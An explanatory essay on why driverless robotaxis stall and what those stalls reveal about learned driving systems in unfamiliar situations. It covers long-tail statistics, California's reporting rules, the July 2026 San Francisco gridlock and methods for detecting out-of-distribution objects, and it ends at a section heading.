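# Robotaxi stalls as evidence about learned systems in unfamiliar situations

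## Driverless fleets and what a stall is

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver in the vehicle. An automated driving system, made up of hardware and software, does the driving. Some of the software is learned from examples, and programmers write the rest. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed ruling of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), cites a similar definition in state law, under which an autonomous vehicle is one whose technology can perform the driving task without a person's active control or monitoring.

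Robotaxis sometimes stop in a traffic lane or a junction and stay there until somebody helps. Usually only one car stops, but on a few occasions dozens or hundreds in the same city have stopped at about the same time.

### The fleets in late 2026

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American robotaxi service. Its blog post *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) put the fleet at 3,000 vehicles, which together drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. The service was open in 14 cities by 2 September, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). By October the fleet had grown to roughly 4,000 vehicles, according to a report by the news site Semafor, cited in Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

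The number of rides is less certain. In March 2026, Waymo announced 500,000 paid rides a week, as InsideEVs reported in *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. On 17 November, a spokesperson was still giving the figure as "over half a million" trips, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. The fleet grew in between, so the figure is best treated as a minimum.

California publishes firmer numbers. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) calculates from the state's data that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September and drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter, nearly half of those miles without a rider. Compared with the minimum national figure, California accounts for at most seven in ten Waymo rides. Much of what outsiders know about the American fleet therefore depends on what the state chooses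 to count.

The largest names in China are Apollo Go, owned by the search company Baidu, and the specialist firms Pony.ai and WeRide. Apollo Go had reached 30 cities worldwide by October 2026. It covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter and over 390 million in total by the end of October, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a report on Baidu's results. The quarterly distance is about 21 million miles, well under Waymo's total for California alone, and may include driving with a safety driver aboard. Some of the 30 cities are at the testing stage while others have full driverless service, and Baidu does not disclose its fleet size, according to Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026). In Wuhan, once its showcase, the company was still preparing a phased return in November after a mass stoppage in March.

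Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and aimed to have 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its stock exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide had over 1,800 vehicles across 13 countries and more than 60 cities on 31 July, according to Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026), though that count does not separate taxis from any other vehicles the company runs.

### From sensor data to motion

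An automated driving system repeats one cycle many times a second. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional design as a chain of modules. Perception turns the raw output of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of objects and where they are. Prediction estimates how the moving objects will travel over the next few seconds. Planning computes a path for the car that avoids collisions and obeys traffic law, and control turns that path into steering, braking and acceleration.

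Suppose a car approaches a junction behind a cyclist. The perception system detects the cyclist twelve metres ahead and a green light. The prediction system assigns, say, an 80% chance that the cyclist rides straight on and a 20% chance of a left turn across the car's path. The planner chooses a path that keeps enough distance for either case, and the controller reduces motor power. A fraction of a second later, new sensor data arrive and the calculation runs again.

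Perception and prediction are usually learned. Nobody can write rules that pick a cyclist out of millions of pixel values, so engineers train a neural network on many labelled examples, adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. For prediction, the examples are recordings of traffic, and the labels are what the road users did next. Control is usually programmed, using equations that relate steering angle and brake pressure to the car's movement.

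Designs differ most in planning. An older planner generates many candidate paths and scores each one with a formula that engineers wrote. A newer one learns from human driving, often within programmed limits on, for example, speed or distance to other objects. Tandon and colleagues note that end-to-end systems, which use learning all the way from sensor data to driving decision, are beginning to challenge the modular design. Pony.ai first pre-trains its driving model in basic skills, then has it practise in simulated traffic through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the results of its own actions. Pony.ai says this practice is necessary because human driving data are limited, especially for rare and dangerous situations.

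### Familiar and unfamiliar situations

Every learned component has a limit that comes from the way engineers fit it. In the simplest case they have $N$ examples, each a situation $x_i$ with a correct answer $y_i$, and they choose the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the average error small:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's answer and $L$ measures how wrong it is. The training distribution is the range of situations the examples came from, weighted by how often each occurs. A low average error on new examples from this distribution is good evidence about how the network will perform in similar situations, but weak evidence about how it will perform in an out-of-distribution situation, meaning one so unlike the training data that past performance is a poor guide.

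At the same junction, the light is now red and a police officer stands in the middle of the road, waving cars through. Tandon and colleagues name this sort of scene, in which human authority overrides the signals, as one that the data represent poorly. If one training example in a million shows it, a network that misreads every such example loses only a millionth of its average accuracy, so correcting the error would barely improve the fit. The network will probably output "pedestrian in the road, red light". Both labels are accurate, but a planner that relies on them will keep the car stopped even though the officer is waving it through.

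Unfamiliarity in this sense is relative to a particular dataset and comes in degrees. The officer may be new to one company's cars but routine for another's. A scene that a human driver finds easy may still be missing from the training data. An unfamiliar scene doesn't always lead to a mistake, because a network sometimes generalises well from examples that only loosely resemble it.

### The vocabulary of stopping

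A driverless system's *operational design domain* is the set of places, weather and road conditions in which its makers intend it to drive. Regulators can narrow it in practice. On 11 November 2026, Waymo suspended passenger rides on freeways in all five markets where it had offered them, after California barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had driven into construction zones (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026).

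"Outside the operational design domain" and "out of distribution" are easy to confuse, but either can be true without the other. Waymo's cars have driven a lot on freeways, yet for now they are not allowed to take passengers there. The officer at the junction is out of distribution but inside the domain, because the junction is on an ordinary city street and the weather is good.

A *fallback* is what the system does when it cannot or should not continue as planned. Typical fallbacks include slowing down, pulling over and switching on the hazard lights. Triggers range from a broken sensor to low confidence in the perception system's output.

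The *minimal risk condition* is the stable, stopped state in which a fallback ends, meant to reduce the risk of a crash. CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites California's regulation, under which a vehicle enters this condition automatically when the driving system fails or when a human driver does not respond to a request to take over. Ideally the car stops at the kerb, but the commission acknowledges that it sometimes stops in an active lane, and there is disagreement about whether such a stop counts as a minimal risk condition.

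*Remote assistance* is advice from a human elsewhere, who does not steer or brake the car. Waymo explains in its February post that its staff do not watch vehicles continuously. They answer specific requests from the driving system, which can use or reject their advice. Some requests are only for confirmation of an action the system already plans to take. In a filing to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) describes cars making these requests at junctions where the traffic lights are out and waiting for an agent's answer, which usually comes promptly.

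A *stall* is an unplanned stop in or beside traffic from which the car does not promptly continue. The term describes what a bystander sees, whatever the cause. A stalled car may have reached a minimal risk condition after a fault, or it may be working normally and waiting for an answer to a confirmation request before driving on.

### What California counts

The industry had no standard term for a robotaxi that gets stuck without hitting anything, so the CPUC made one. Its staff had first proposed that companies report every minimal risk condition. Waymo, Cruise and Zoox wanted to report only cars that somebody had to retrieve by hand. San Francisco's transport agencies argued that even a record of every call for remote help could be useful. In November 2024 the commission settled on the "stoppage event", in which a vehicle has stopped, cannot proceed without outside assistance, and stays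 stopped for longer than a set time.

A stop of 30 seconds or more counts towards the fleet's monthly totals. If the stop lasts two minutes or more, the company must also file an individual record, but only if the car was in passenger service, which includes driving to a pick-up and waiting for a booking. People who quote the measure normally mean the two-minute version.

The details of the definition matter more than the thresholds. Waiting at a red light, yielding and letting passengers in or out do not count as stopping. But if a stop becomes a stoppage event, its duration counts from the moment the wheels stopped, even if the car first stopped for a routine reason. Outside assistance includes remote guidance as well as a visit from a technician or firefighter.

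Suppose a robotaxi joins a queue at a congested merge and stands still for 100 seconds behind a stationary van. The software then sends remote assistance a query about whether the van is parked, and ten seconds later an agent replies that it is queuing. The traffic clears after another twenty seconds and the car drives on. The log records a 130-second stop that included remote help, so the company may well report it as a stoppage event, although a human taxi driver would have waited just as long in the same queue.

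Waymo objects in its filing that its count of stoppage events may include stops caused by a congested merge or a stationary vehicle ahead. It adds that nobody can tell for certain whether the remote help was necessary without an expert review of each stop. Waymo has an obvious interest in making the numbers look unreliable, but its objection follows from the wording of the rule. The commission chose that wording deliberately because it wanted broad data on stops with a variety of causes. The share of counted stops caused by ordinary congestion remains unknown.

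The measure also misses stops that end without help, so a car that blocks a lane for three minutes and then recovers on its own does not count as a stoppage event. Data for the first quarter of 2025 need separate treatment because the commission told companies already in its main deployment programme to report every stop of two minutes or more, whether or not the car had needed help.

Hubbard finds that Waymo's remote team helped cars in California during 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026. That is about four stops for every hundred rides, or one for roughly every 206 miles. The rate per mile was the same in the previous quarter.

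For each longer stop, the commission requires companies to report at least the time, the position, what the car was blocking (a bike lane, a crosswalk, the way out of a fire station), the effect on any passenger, and how the stop ended. They don't have to report why the car stopped. The staff originally proposed requiring a narrative description of each event, but the adopted list doesn't include one. In January 2026, Waymo was still claiming confidentiality over the stoppage data in its quarterly reports.

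The public record is fairly good on where robotaxis stall and for how long, but poor on why. A robotaxi stopped in a lane with its hazard lights on may have met a scene unlike anything in its training data. It may also have lost its data connection, sent a routine question when every remote agent was busy, or got stuck behind a van. A bystander would see the same thing in each case. A car may also misread an unfamiliar scene and drive on, which leaves no stall to count. Since the cause of a stall is usually hidden, what can anyone infer from it about how a learned system behaves in situations its training did not cover?

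## Why a growing fleet keeps meeting new situations

Each kind of unfamiliar situation is very rare, but there are so many kinds that a fleet often meets one. Engineers call this the long tail.

### How rare events add up

Suppose 10,000 kinds of situation, such as a police officer waving cars through a red light or a mattress sliding off a van, each occur on average once in 10 million miles. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would wait about a thousand years for any particular kind. But together the situations occur about once in 1,000 miles, so that driver would meet about ten a year. A fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in February 2026, would meet about 4,000 a week.

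Early on, most of these are new to the fleet, but repeats soon take over. If each kind turns up independently and at a steady rate, the probability that the fleet has not yet met a particular kind after $m$ miles is

$$e^{-m/10{,}000{,}000}$$

After 10 million miles, or two and a half weeks of driving, the chance that a given kind is still unseen is $e^{-1}$, about 37%, so roughly 3,700 of the 10,000 kinds are still unseen. After 100 million miles, about half a year, the expected number of unseen kinds is below one. If roads were like this, a company could keep driving until its fleet had met every kind at least once.

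But that result depends on every kind being equally rare. The fleet might also face 100,000 kinds that each occur once in 100 million miles, and a million kinds that each occur once in a billion. Each of the three groups would then produce one event per 1,000 miles, and the tail would be much heavier. The table shows the chance that the next rare event is a kind the fleet has never met.

| Miles driven so far | Time at 4 million miles a week | 10,000 equally rare kinds | Heavier tail |
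|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2.5 weeks | 37% | 75% |
| 100 million | 25 weeks | under 0.01% | 42% |
| 1 billion | almost 5 years | practically 0% | 12% |

With the heavier tail, a fleet that has driven a billion miles still meets almost 1,500 situations a week of kinds it hasn't met before. These numbers are invented. The real rate depends heavily on the shape of the tail, which nobody knows for real roads.

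Nobody can list the kinds in advance either, which seems to rule out measuring how much remains unseen. The Good–Turing estimate, which takes its name from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gets round this by counting the kinds that have turned up exactly once. If a fleet has logged $N$ rare events, and $n_1$ kinds appear only once in the log, then

$$P(\text{next event is of an unseen kind}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

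In the example with equally rare kinds, the fleet logs about 10,000 events in its first 10 million miles, and about 3,700 kinds appear exactly once. The estimate is 37%, which is the right answer. It also works when the rates differ. A kind that occurs at rate $\lambda_i$ per mile has probability $\lambda_i m e^{-\lambda_i m}$ of turning up exactly once in $m$ miles. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by the expected number of events, $m\sum_i \lambda_i$, gives

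$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i m}}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

which is the share of future events that will come from kinds still unseen.

This estimate is harder to apply to a real fleet. It assumes that the future resembles the past, so a log from Phoenix is a poor guide to a first winter in Denver. Someone also has to decide what counts as a kind. If engineers file every odd object in the road under "debris", few kinds will appear only once and the estimate will look reassuring. The log also has to include events the car failed to notice. Outsiders can't do the calculation from California's stoppage records, because companies don't have to report why a car stopped.

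### Why more driving may not be enough

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicles, has long argued that there are too many kinds of rare situations for a company to fix them one at a time. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that simply driving, failing and fixing might never make the cars acceptably safe. Each fix removes one kind of surprise, but if enough other kinds remain, the total risk hardly falls. Koopman concluded that a car must also be able to detect when it is facing a surprise.

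Koopman's later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, illustrates the argument with a lottery. Someone who studies a million Powerball tickets will probably not see a prize of a million dollars or more, even though the lottery does award them. Similarly, a situation can occur in the traffic that engineers sampled and still be missing from their sample. A network that was never trained on an example of the situation is no better prepared for it just because it is technically in distribution.

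The long tail also includes unusual combinations of ordinary objects. Koopman compares a stop sign on a fixed pole, with a pedestrian resting a hand on it, to a stop sign on a loose pole held by a construction worker. The car should stop at the fixed sign, let the pedestrian cross if necessary and drive on. It should wait at the worker's sign until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent dataset contains people, poles and stop signs, so the difficulty lies in how they are combined. Two hundred familiar elements make 19,900 pairs and over 1.3 million triples. Most of these make no difference to how a car should drive, but even a small fraction that does would make a long list.

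Koopman grants that companies don't need to catch every case, only enough that people will accept the remaining risk. Koopman thinks that point is easily a decade away, if companies can reach it at all, and that the cars will depend on human helpers until then. The decade is a judgement and isn't derived from the distribution of rare cases, which Koopman hasn't measured.

Koopman worries mainly about situations that are missing from the data. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022), both at the University of Michigan, argue that a rare situation is hard to learn from even when the data include it.

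Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps. Each step follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change improves performance fastest, and engineers estimate the gradient by averaging over a sample of examples. Liu and Feng divide the examples into ordinary driving and rare critical events such as crashes and near misses. In their model the contributions of ordinary driving cancel out on average, so all the useful signal comes from the critical events. But ordinary examples still add random noise to every step. An estimate that counts only the critical events has the same average and less noise. If critical events make up a fraction $\rho$ of the data, Liu and Feng prove that, under one further assumption,

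$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}} \ge \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{critical}}}{\rho}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance, a measure of noise, that each example contributes. With one critical event in a million, the ordinary estimate is at least a million times as noisy. To get an equally precise step, engineers would need at least a million times as many examples.

Liu and Feng also assume that the size of an example's contribution does not depend on whether the example is critical. They say this is particularly plausible at the beginning of training, when the parameters are still random. It looks less plausible later, because a network that has learned ordinary driving makes only small errors on ordinary examples. Those examples should then contribute little noise, while a rare event that the network gets badly wrong can produce a large correction. So the factor of a million seems to fit the start of training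 better than it fits a mature system.

The theorem also suggests a remedy, training mainly on the critical events, and much of the industry's work on rare situations follows some version of it. Liu and Feng acknowledge that the hard part is deciding which events are critical. Crashes alone are not enough, because the network also needs near misses to learn how to avoid a crash.

Liu and Feng write about events like deaths, which occur about once per 100 million miles with human drivers. Stops that need remote help are far more common. Hubbard calculates roughly one per 206 miles in California. A company with that many stops has plenty of examples of stalling in general, but it may have only one or two examples of any particular cause.

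### What growth does to the numbers

Both arguments predict that a fleet will keep meeting new situations as it expands. In August 2026 the New York Times examined whether this was happening at Waymo. The Star also ran the article, under the title *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*. Waymo's fleet had grown from about 700 cars in early 2025 to nearly 4,000, and in the preceding month the company had gone fully driverless in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. "Edge cases", the industry's name for unscripted situations that nobody trained the cars to handle, seemed to be accumulating.

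Waymo's spokesperson, Sandy Karp, replied that the rate of edge cases was decreasing as the company expanded. Both can be true, because the rate per mile can fall while the weekly total rises. If a fleet becomes 5.7 times as large and each car drives as much as before, it will meet more new kinds of edge case each week unless the number of new kinds per mile falls to about 18% of its old level. If every tenfold increase in accumulated mileage halved that number, reaching that level would take more than 300 times the accumulated mileage. In that case, the public would see more and more strange incidents even though each car was steadily improving.

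The Star reports that Waymo issued three federal recalls for software problems between December 2025 and August 2026, after three in the previous 22 months. The monthly rate almost tripled, but the growth of the fleet alone could explain that. Karp called the recent recalls proactive, and recalls are in any case a poor measure of how often the cars meet new situations.

Waymo's better reply to Koopman is about generalisation. A network that can drive round a mattress may not need to see a sofa before it can drive round one, but the arithmetic above treats every kind of situation as a separate lesson. Franklin Trujillo, who leads Waymo's expansion into new cities, told the newspaper that the aim is to handle edge cases "regardless if we've seen them before", and that software developed in one city increasingly works in the next without retraining. Trujillo also cited Waymo's figure of 94%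 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers.

If that is right, there are effectively far fewer kinds than a list of scenes would suggest. Moving to a new city without retraining is decent evidence for this, though more for unfamiliar streets than for unfamiliar events. The crash figure, which is Waymo's own, weakens the more pessimistic remarks in Liu and Feng's paper, which described autonomous vehicles in 2022 as significantly less safe than human drivers. But it is little evidence about stalls, since a car that stops in every uncertain situation can have an excellent crash record and still block the road.

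Other critics doubt that the troublesome situations are rare. Matthew Raifman, who leads research on autonomous vehicles and policy at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that tens of thousands of people converging on a marathon or festival is a normal weekend in a big city. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the federal road safety regulator, wrote in July that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". On this view, companies could have prepared for many of their failures, and the long tail is partly an excuse. Koopman's definition of an edge case can include situations that are common on the road, because it covers anything under-represented in the training data.

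### San Francisco on 4 July 2026

On Independence Day, more than 100,000 people came to northern San Francisco to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge, and dozens of Waymo cars stalled.

According to The Star, Waymo prepared for the evening by sending an employee to the city's emergency operations centre and agreeing to restrict where riders could hail its cars. It also had a team that could take manual control of stuck vehicles. But reports of stalled cars reached the centre more than two hours before the show began at 9:30 pm. Several of those cars ran out of battery, tow trucks could not get through the traffic, and two hours passed before the cars were gone.

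Congestion was already severe by then. Barmann's *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (2026) reports that Uber told the city 66% of its drivers in the Presidio, the park next to the bridge, were moving at 10 miles per hour or less at 9 pm. That was twice as bad as on a busy air-show Saturday the previous October. A long line of stalled Waymos blocked Edie Road, a key connector in the park. KQED's *Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) covers a letter in which San Francisco's mayor wrote that the cars had struggled with the growing traffic and crowds even before the fireworks. By the end of the show they were stuck in travel lanes, with shuttle buses trapped behind them.

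Two causes of the July Fourth stalls are well established, and both could have stopped cars even if their neural networks misread nothing. The first is extreme congestion, which Waymo, Uber and the city all describe. It also slowed other vehicles. A bus passenger quoted in KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026) said the bus had travelled less than a block in 45 minutes. The second is that some cars ran out of charge while idling and needed a tow. Waymo confirmed this to KQED but declined to say how many.

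Accounts differ on how much of the gridlock the cars caused. Uber blamed Waymo for obstructing a few key roads, but Uber is a competitor. Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, called the stalled cars only one part of a "stew of bad things", even though he wants tighter rules for Waymo. The cars were probably both caught in the gridlock and a cause of it. Traffic kept them idling until some batteries died, and the dead cars then blocked lanes, which kept tow trucks away.

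Waymo also blamed unplanned road closures, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). The local site Underscore SF objects that the city had announced many of the closures weeks in advance. Stalls at those closures would reflect poor preparation more than surprise, but nobody has published a list of the closures the cars encountered.

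It is also unclear why cars that still had charge stayed where they were. In ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), Koopman suggested two possible reasons: a car without a data connection can't get help, and a few dozen remote assistants can't free 100 cars at once. Many people in the area reported losing mobile phone service, but nobody has shown that the cars lost their data connections or that requests for help went unanswered. The mayor's remark about crowds might mean that the driving software couldn't handle dense traffic and pedestrians, but the cars might also have been physically blocked, which would look much the same to a bystander.

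In July, the county's transportation authority noted that city supervisors had asked for an explanation and a hearing (SFCTA, 2026). KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reports that the city restricted driverless cars during Fleet Week in October, citing "lessons learned" from 4 July. No official finding on the causes seems to be public.

The night's best evidence about learned behaviour comes from cars that kept moving. At least two Waymos drove over lit fireworks, and one of them, which was empty, caught fire. Rose Peterson, a passenger in another, saw a man run into the junction where her car had stopped, put a firework on the road and light it. The car then drove over it as it exploded. Either the software did not detect the firework, or it detected it but did not wait. Peterson's car later stalled at another junction, and Waymo hasn't explained why.

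### Four causes of a stall

To learn anything from a stall, an investigator has to separate causes that look alike from the street. Four are enough for most purposes.

An *unfamiliar scene* contains something rare or absent in the training data, such as a flooded road. An *unfamiliar combination* contains familiar things arranged in a way that changes what the car should do, such as a stop sign held by a construction worker.

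A *fleet-wide load* is a demand on the whole service that nobody planned for. One example was the gridlock of 4 July, which drained batteries that were working normally. Another was the power cut of December 2025, which knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco and left robotaxis stopped in the roadway (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). A *technical fault* is a breakdown of equipment, software or communications. It can stop one car or, as apparently happened in Wuhan in March 2026, a large part of a fleet.

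Only unfamiliar scenes and unfamiliar combinations give direct evidence about learned behaviour. Loads and faults show how well a company has planned its batteries, staffing and networks, which has little to do with generalisation. Koopman's essay counts any mistake by the car as an edge case by definition, unless equipment is defective. That seems too broad for explaining stalls. A car may stop because a programmed rule requires it to ask for confirmation, and stay stopped because every assistant is busy, without any gap in its training data.

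If a competent human driver would also have been stuck in the same car on the same street, as with a flat battery or solid gridlock, the stall is almost no evidence about the car's learned parts. If the human would have driven on, an unfamiliar situation may have caused the stall, but so could a broken sensor or a cautious rule.

One stalled car can also stall the cars behind it. Sam Gebler, president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, told KQED that robotaxis sometimes travel in a long line, and that when the first one doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". Twenty stalls on one street may therefore come from a single unfamiliar scene at the front of the line, or from a first car that stopped for some other reason.

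## How a driving system judges that it is unsure

A driving system can only estimate whether a scene is unfamiliar. It calculates indirect measures of unfamiliarity from its sensor data and the internal workings of its networks, and it slows down or stops when one of them crosses a threshold. Each measure misses some unfamiliar scenes and flags some ordinary ones.

### From a strange object to a halted car

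Suppose a surfboard has fallen off a roof rack and lies in the lane 40 metres ahead, and the training data contain no surfboards. The car's lidar picks up a few dozen points from it. The perception network can only assign classes it has learned, such as road, vehicle and vegetation, so any label it gives those points will be wrong. A monitor, which may be a small extra network, computes a measure of uncertainty from the class scores or other numbers inside the perception network.

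Single readings are noisy, so a sensible design checks whether the uncertainty lasts for several frames. If it does, the planner can treat the spot as an obstacle of unknown type. It slows the car, which gives the sensors time to collect more points, and searches for a way round. If every candidate path runs over the obstacle or into oncoming traffic, the car brakes to a stop and may request remote assistance.

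Tandon and colleagues write that systems measure uncertainty in object detection, forecasts of movement, and motion planning. A car can therefore halt even when it has labelled everything in a scene correctly, because it can't forecast what the people there will do. If the network instead labels the surfboard "road" with high confidence, the later steps get no signal to slow the car.

### Signals of doubt

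The cheapest signal is the classifier's own confidence. The network gives each class $k$ a raw score $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into proportions that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the surfboard's points score 6 for road, 1 for vegetation and 0 for person, the confidence in "road" is 99.1%. Scores of −4, −9 and −10 also give 99.1%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. So the confidence can be as high as it is on clean asphalt even when the network has found little evidence for any class.

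Monitoring the highest raw score avoids that problem, but strange objects can get high raw scores too. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf et al., 2025) found that networks tended to label strange objects as familiar ones with high confidence. If the detector misses an object completely, it produces no label whose confidence could be checked.

Engineers can also train several networks separately on the same data and measure how much they disagree. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) uses the standard deviation of the networks' probabilities for a stop sign as a stand-in for uncertainty. The standard deviation is about one percentage point if three networks give 96%, 95% and 94%, but over 30 points if they give 95%, 60% and 20%.

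The members of such an ensemble learn from the same data, so gaps in that data can lead them to agree on the same mistake. They can also disagree because a situation is difficult, even if it is familiar. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examines the 100 most uncertain moments in a run of simulated driving. In 83 of them, the car was interacting with other road users, often while changing lanes or crossing a junction. In the other 17, nobody could see a reason for the uncertainty. Only seven of the 100 moments involved a collision.

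Ensembles are slow as well. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026) reports that a three-network ensemble took 287 milliseconds per scan when the networks ran in parallel and 861 when they ran one after another. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 4 metres in the shorter time and 12 in the longer.

Their own method takes 38 milliseconds and relies mainly on distance from the training data. A network's inner layers turn each input into a list of numbers, its features, and inputs of the same class tend to have similar features. The method stores a typical list for each class and measures how far a new input is from the nearest one. But the network learned its features to tell known classes apart, so they may leave out what makes a new object unusual. If a surfboard's features mainly reflect that it is flat and low, they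 could be close to those of road, so the method could miss it. Mosco and colleagues also note that ordinary surfaces far from the car, where lidar points are sparse, often cause false alarms.

A driving system can also use reconstruction error. A network learns to rebuild normal scenes from a compressed version or from stored patterns, and a poor copy suggests that the scene contains something new. Sometimes the network generalises so well that it rebuilds the strange object too. *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (2025) describes an earlier design that adds a memory module to limit this. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection*, note the opposite failure, where normal variation outdoors produces large errors. They got much better results by checking whether the pattern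 of errors was unusual, and whether it persisted across scans and neighbouring points, than by using the size of the error alone.

Runtime checks look further down the chain, at forecasts and plans. One option is to compare each forecast with what the road user then did. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, build on a standard method that keeps a running total of evidence:

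$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{g(\epsilon_t)}{f(\epsilon_t)}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon_t$ is the forecast error at step $t$, and $f$ and $g$ give the likelihood of such an error in familiar and unfamiliar traffic, respectively. Errors typical of unfamiliar traffic raise the running total, other errors lower it towards zero, and the alarm sounds when the total passes a limit.

A single fixed limit on forecast error works badly because forecasts are normally much worse in a busy city centre than on a motorway, so a limit that suits the motorway will trigger constant alarms in the city. Guo and Su's version estimates whether errors are currently low or high and adjusts the limit. In their tests, the false-alarm rate was about 3.5%, and the monitor took 8 to 12 steps to detect a change, depending on how much information it had in advance about unfamiliar errors. At two steps a second,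 that would be four to six seconds, which is a long time for a car in traffic. They created the unfamiliar traffic artificially, by altering recorded paths to make the forecasts fail, so performance in real unfamiliar traffic could be better or worse.

Other runtime checks estimate whether the current situation is dangerous. *LSRE* (2025) reports a test of one such check on 30 minutes of uneventful simulated driving, where any alarm would be false. The check flagged 8.29% of frames. Smoothing the signal over time cut this to 0.98%, but waiting for a signal to persist generally delays true alarms too. Any check on a plan also inherits the perception system's mistakes. If the car has labelled the surfboard "road", a plan to drive over it will pass a collision check.

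### How well detectors of strange objects work

The most demanding public evidence comes from Nekrasov and colleagues' STU dataset. They placed objects that do not appear in the training data, such as buckets, chairs and a computer monitor, on quiet roads, with a spotter at each end to watch for traffic. They then drove past at up to 50 km/h, recording with a lidar and eight cameras. They also recorded a few objects they found on public roads. A pre-trained network produced initial labels for the lidar points, and three annotators refined them and checked each other's work. Of the 70 sequences with strange objects, 19 are public, for validation, and 51 form a hidden test set.

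Researchers usually score a detector by setting its threshold so that it catches 95% of the points on strange objects, then counting the share of normal points that it wrongly flags. In *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) made large gains by training on artificial obstacles, which they created by raising patches of road surface in recorded scans. Jiang and colleagues also used artificial obstacles and combined reconstruction error with a classifier.

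| Main signal | Source of the result | False alarms, public sequences | False alarms, hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw class score | Li and colleagues | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Disagreement among three networks | Li and colleagues | 37.3% | 58.1% |
| Distance from typical features | Mosco and colleagues | 34.9% | 34.3% |
| Classifier trained on artificial obstacles | Li and colleagues | 9.6% | 21.7% |
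| Reconstruction error with context | Jiang and colleagues | 0.69% | – |
| Reconstruction and classifier combined | Jiang and colleagues | 0.08% | – |

The best false-alarm rate on the public sequences fell from 37% in May 2025 to 0.08% in November 2026. The table's rows differ in training data, and Jiang and colleagues' methods also use up to four earlier scans, so comparing the rows doesn't isolate the value of each signal. A hidden-test result for Jiang and colleagues' detector would also be useful, because the false-alarm rate of Li and colleagues' method more than doubled on that test.

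The results are worse for whole objects. Jiang and colleagues' combined detector found 66% of the strange objects, counting each object once per scan. It outlined 1,531 correctly, missed about 800 and reported 331 that did not match a real one. A detector can catch 95% of the points and still miss a third of the objects, probably because large, nearby objects supply most of the points. The scoring is also strict, since an object counts as missed if the outline overlaps it too little.

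The dataset covers only unfamiliar objects. Nekrasov and colleagues deliberately left out unusual situations such as collisions and unexpected driving, so a good score doesn't measure how well a system handles unfamiliar combinations like the stop sign in a construction worker's hand.

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested a harder task, identifying when a detector has missed an ordinary road user. They left a standard lidar detector unchanged and trained a small network on summaries of the detector's internal activity over four frames. The test used 6,019 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. In 918 of them, about 15%, the detector had missed or badly misplaced at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead.

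To catch 95% of those frames, the monitor had to raise a false alarm in 75.9% of the others. At that setting, it would sound in almost four out of five frames, and only about 18% of its alarms would be correct, barely better than picking frames at random. When it was set to catch only half of the bad frames, the false-alarm rate fell to 23.9%. The detector's own confidence scores were worse than chance at identifying bad frames. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because frames with a missed object tend to be crowded, and a crowded frame is more likely to contain at least one object that the detector identifies with very high confidence.

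The two tests are hard to compare directly, but the difference between them makes sense. A surfboard on an empty road gives the monitor a cluster of points to score, while a pedestrian the detector missed behind a parked van may give it almost none.

### When doubt should stop the car

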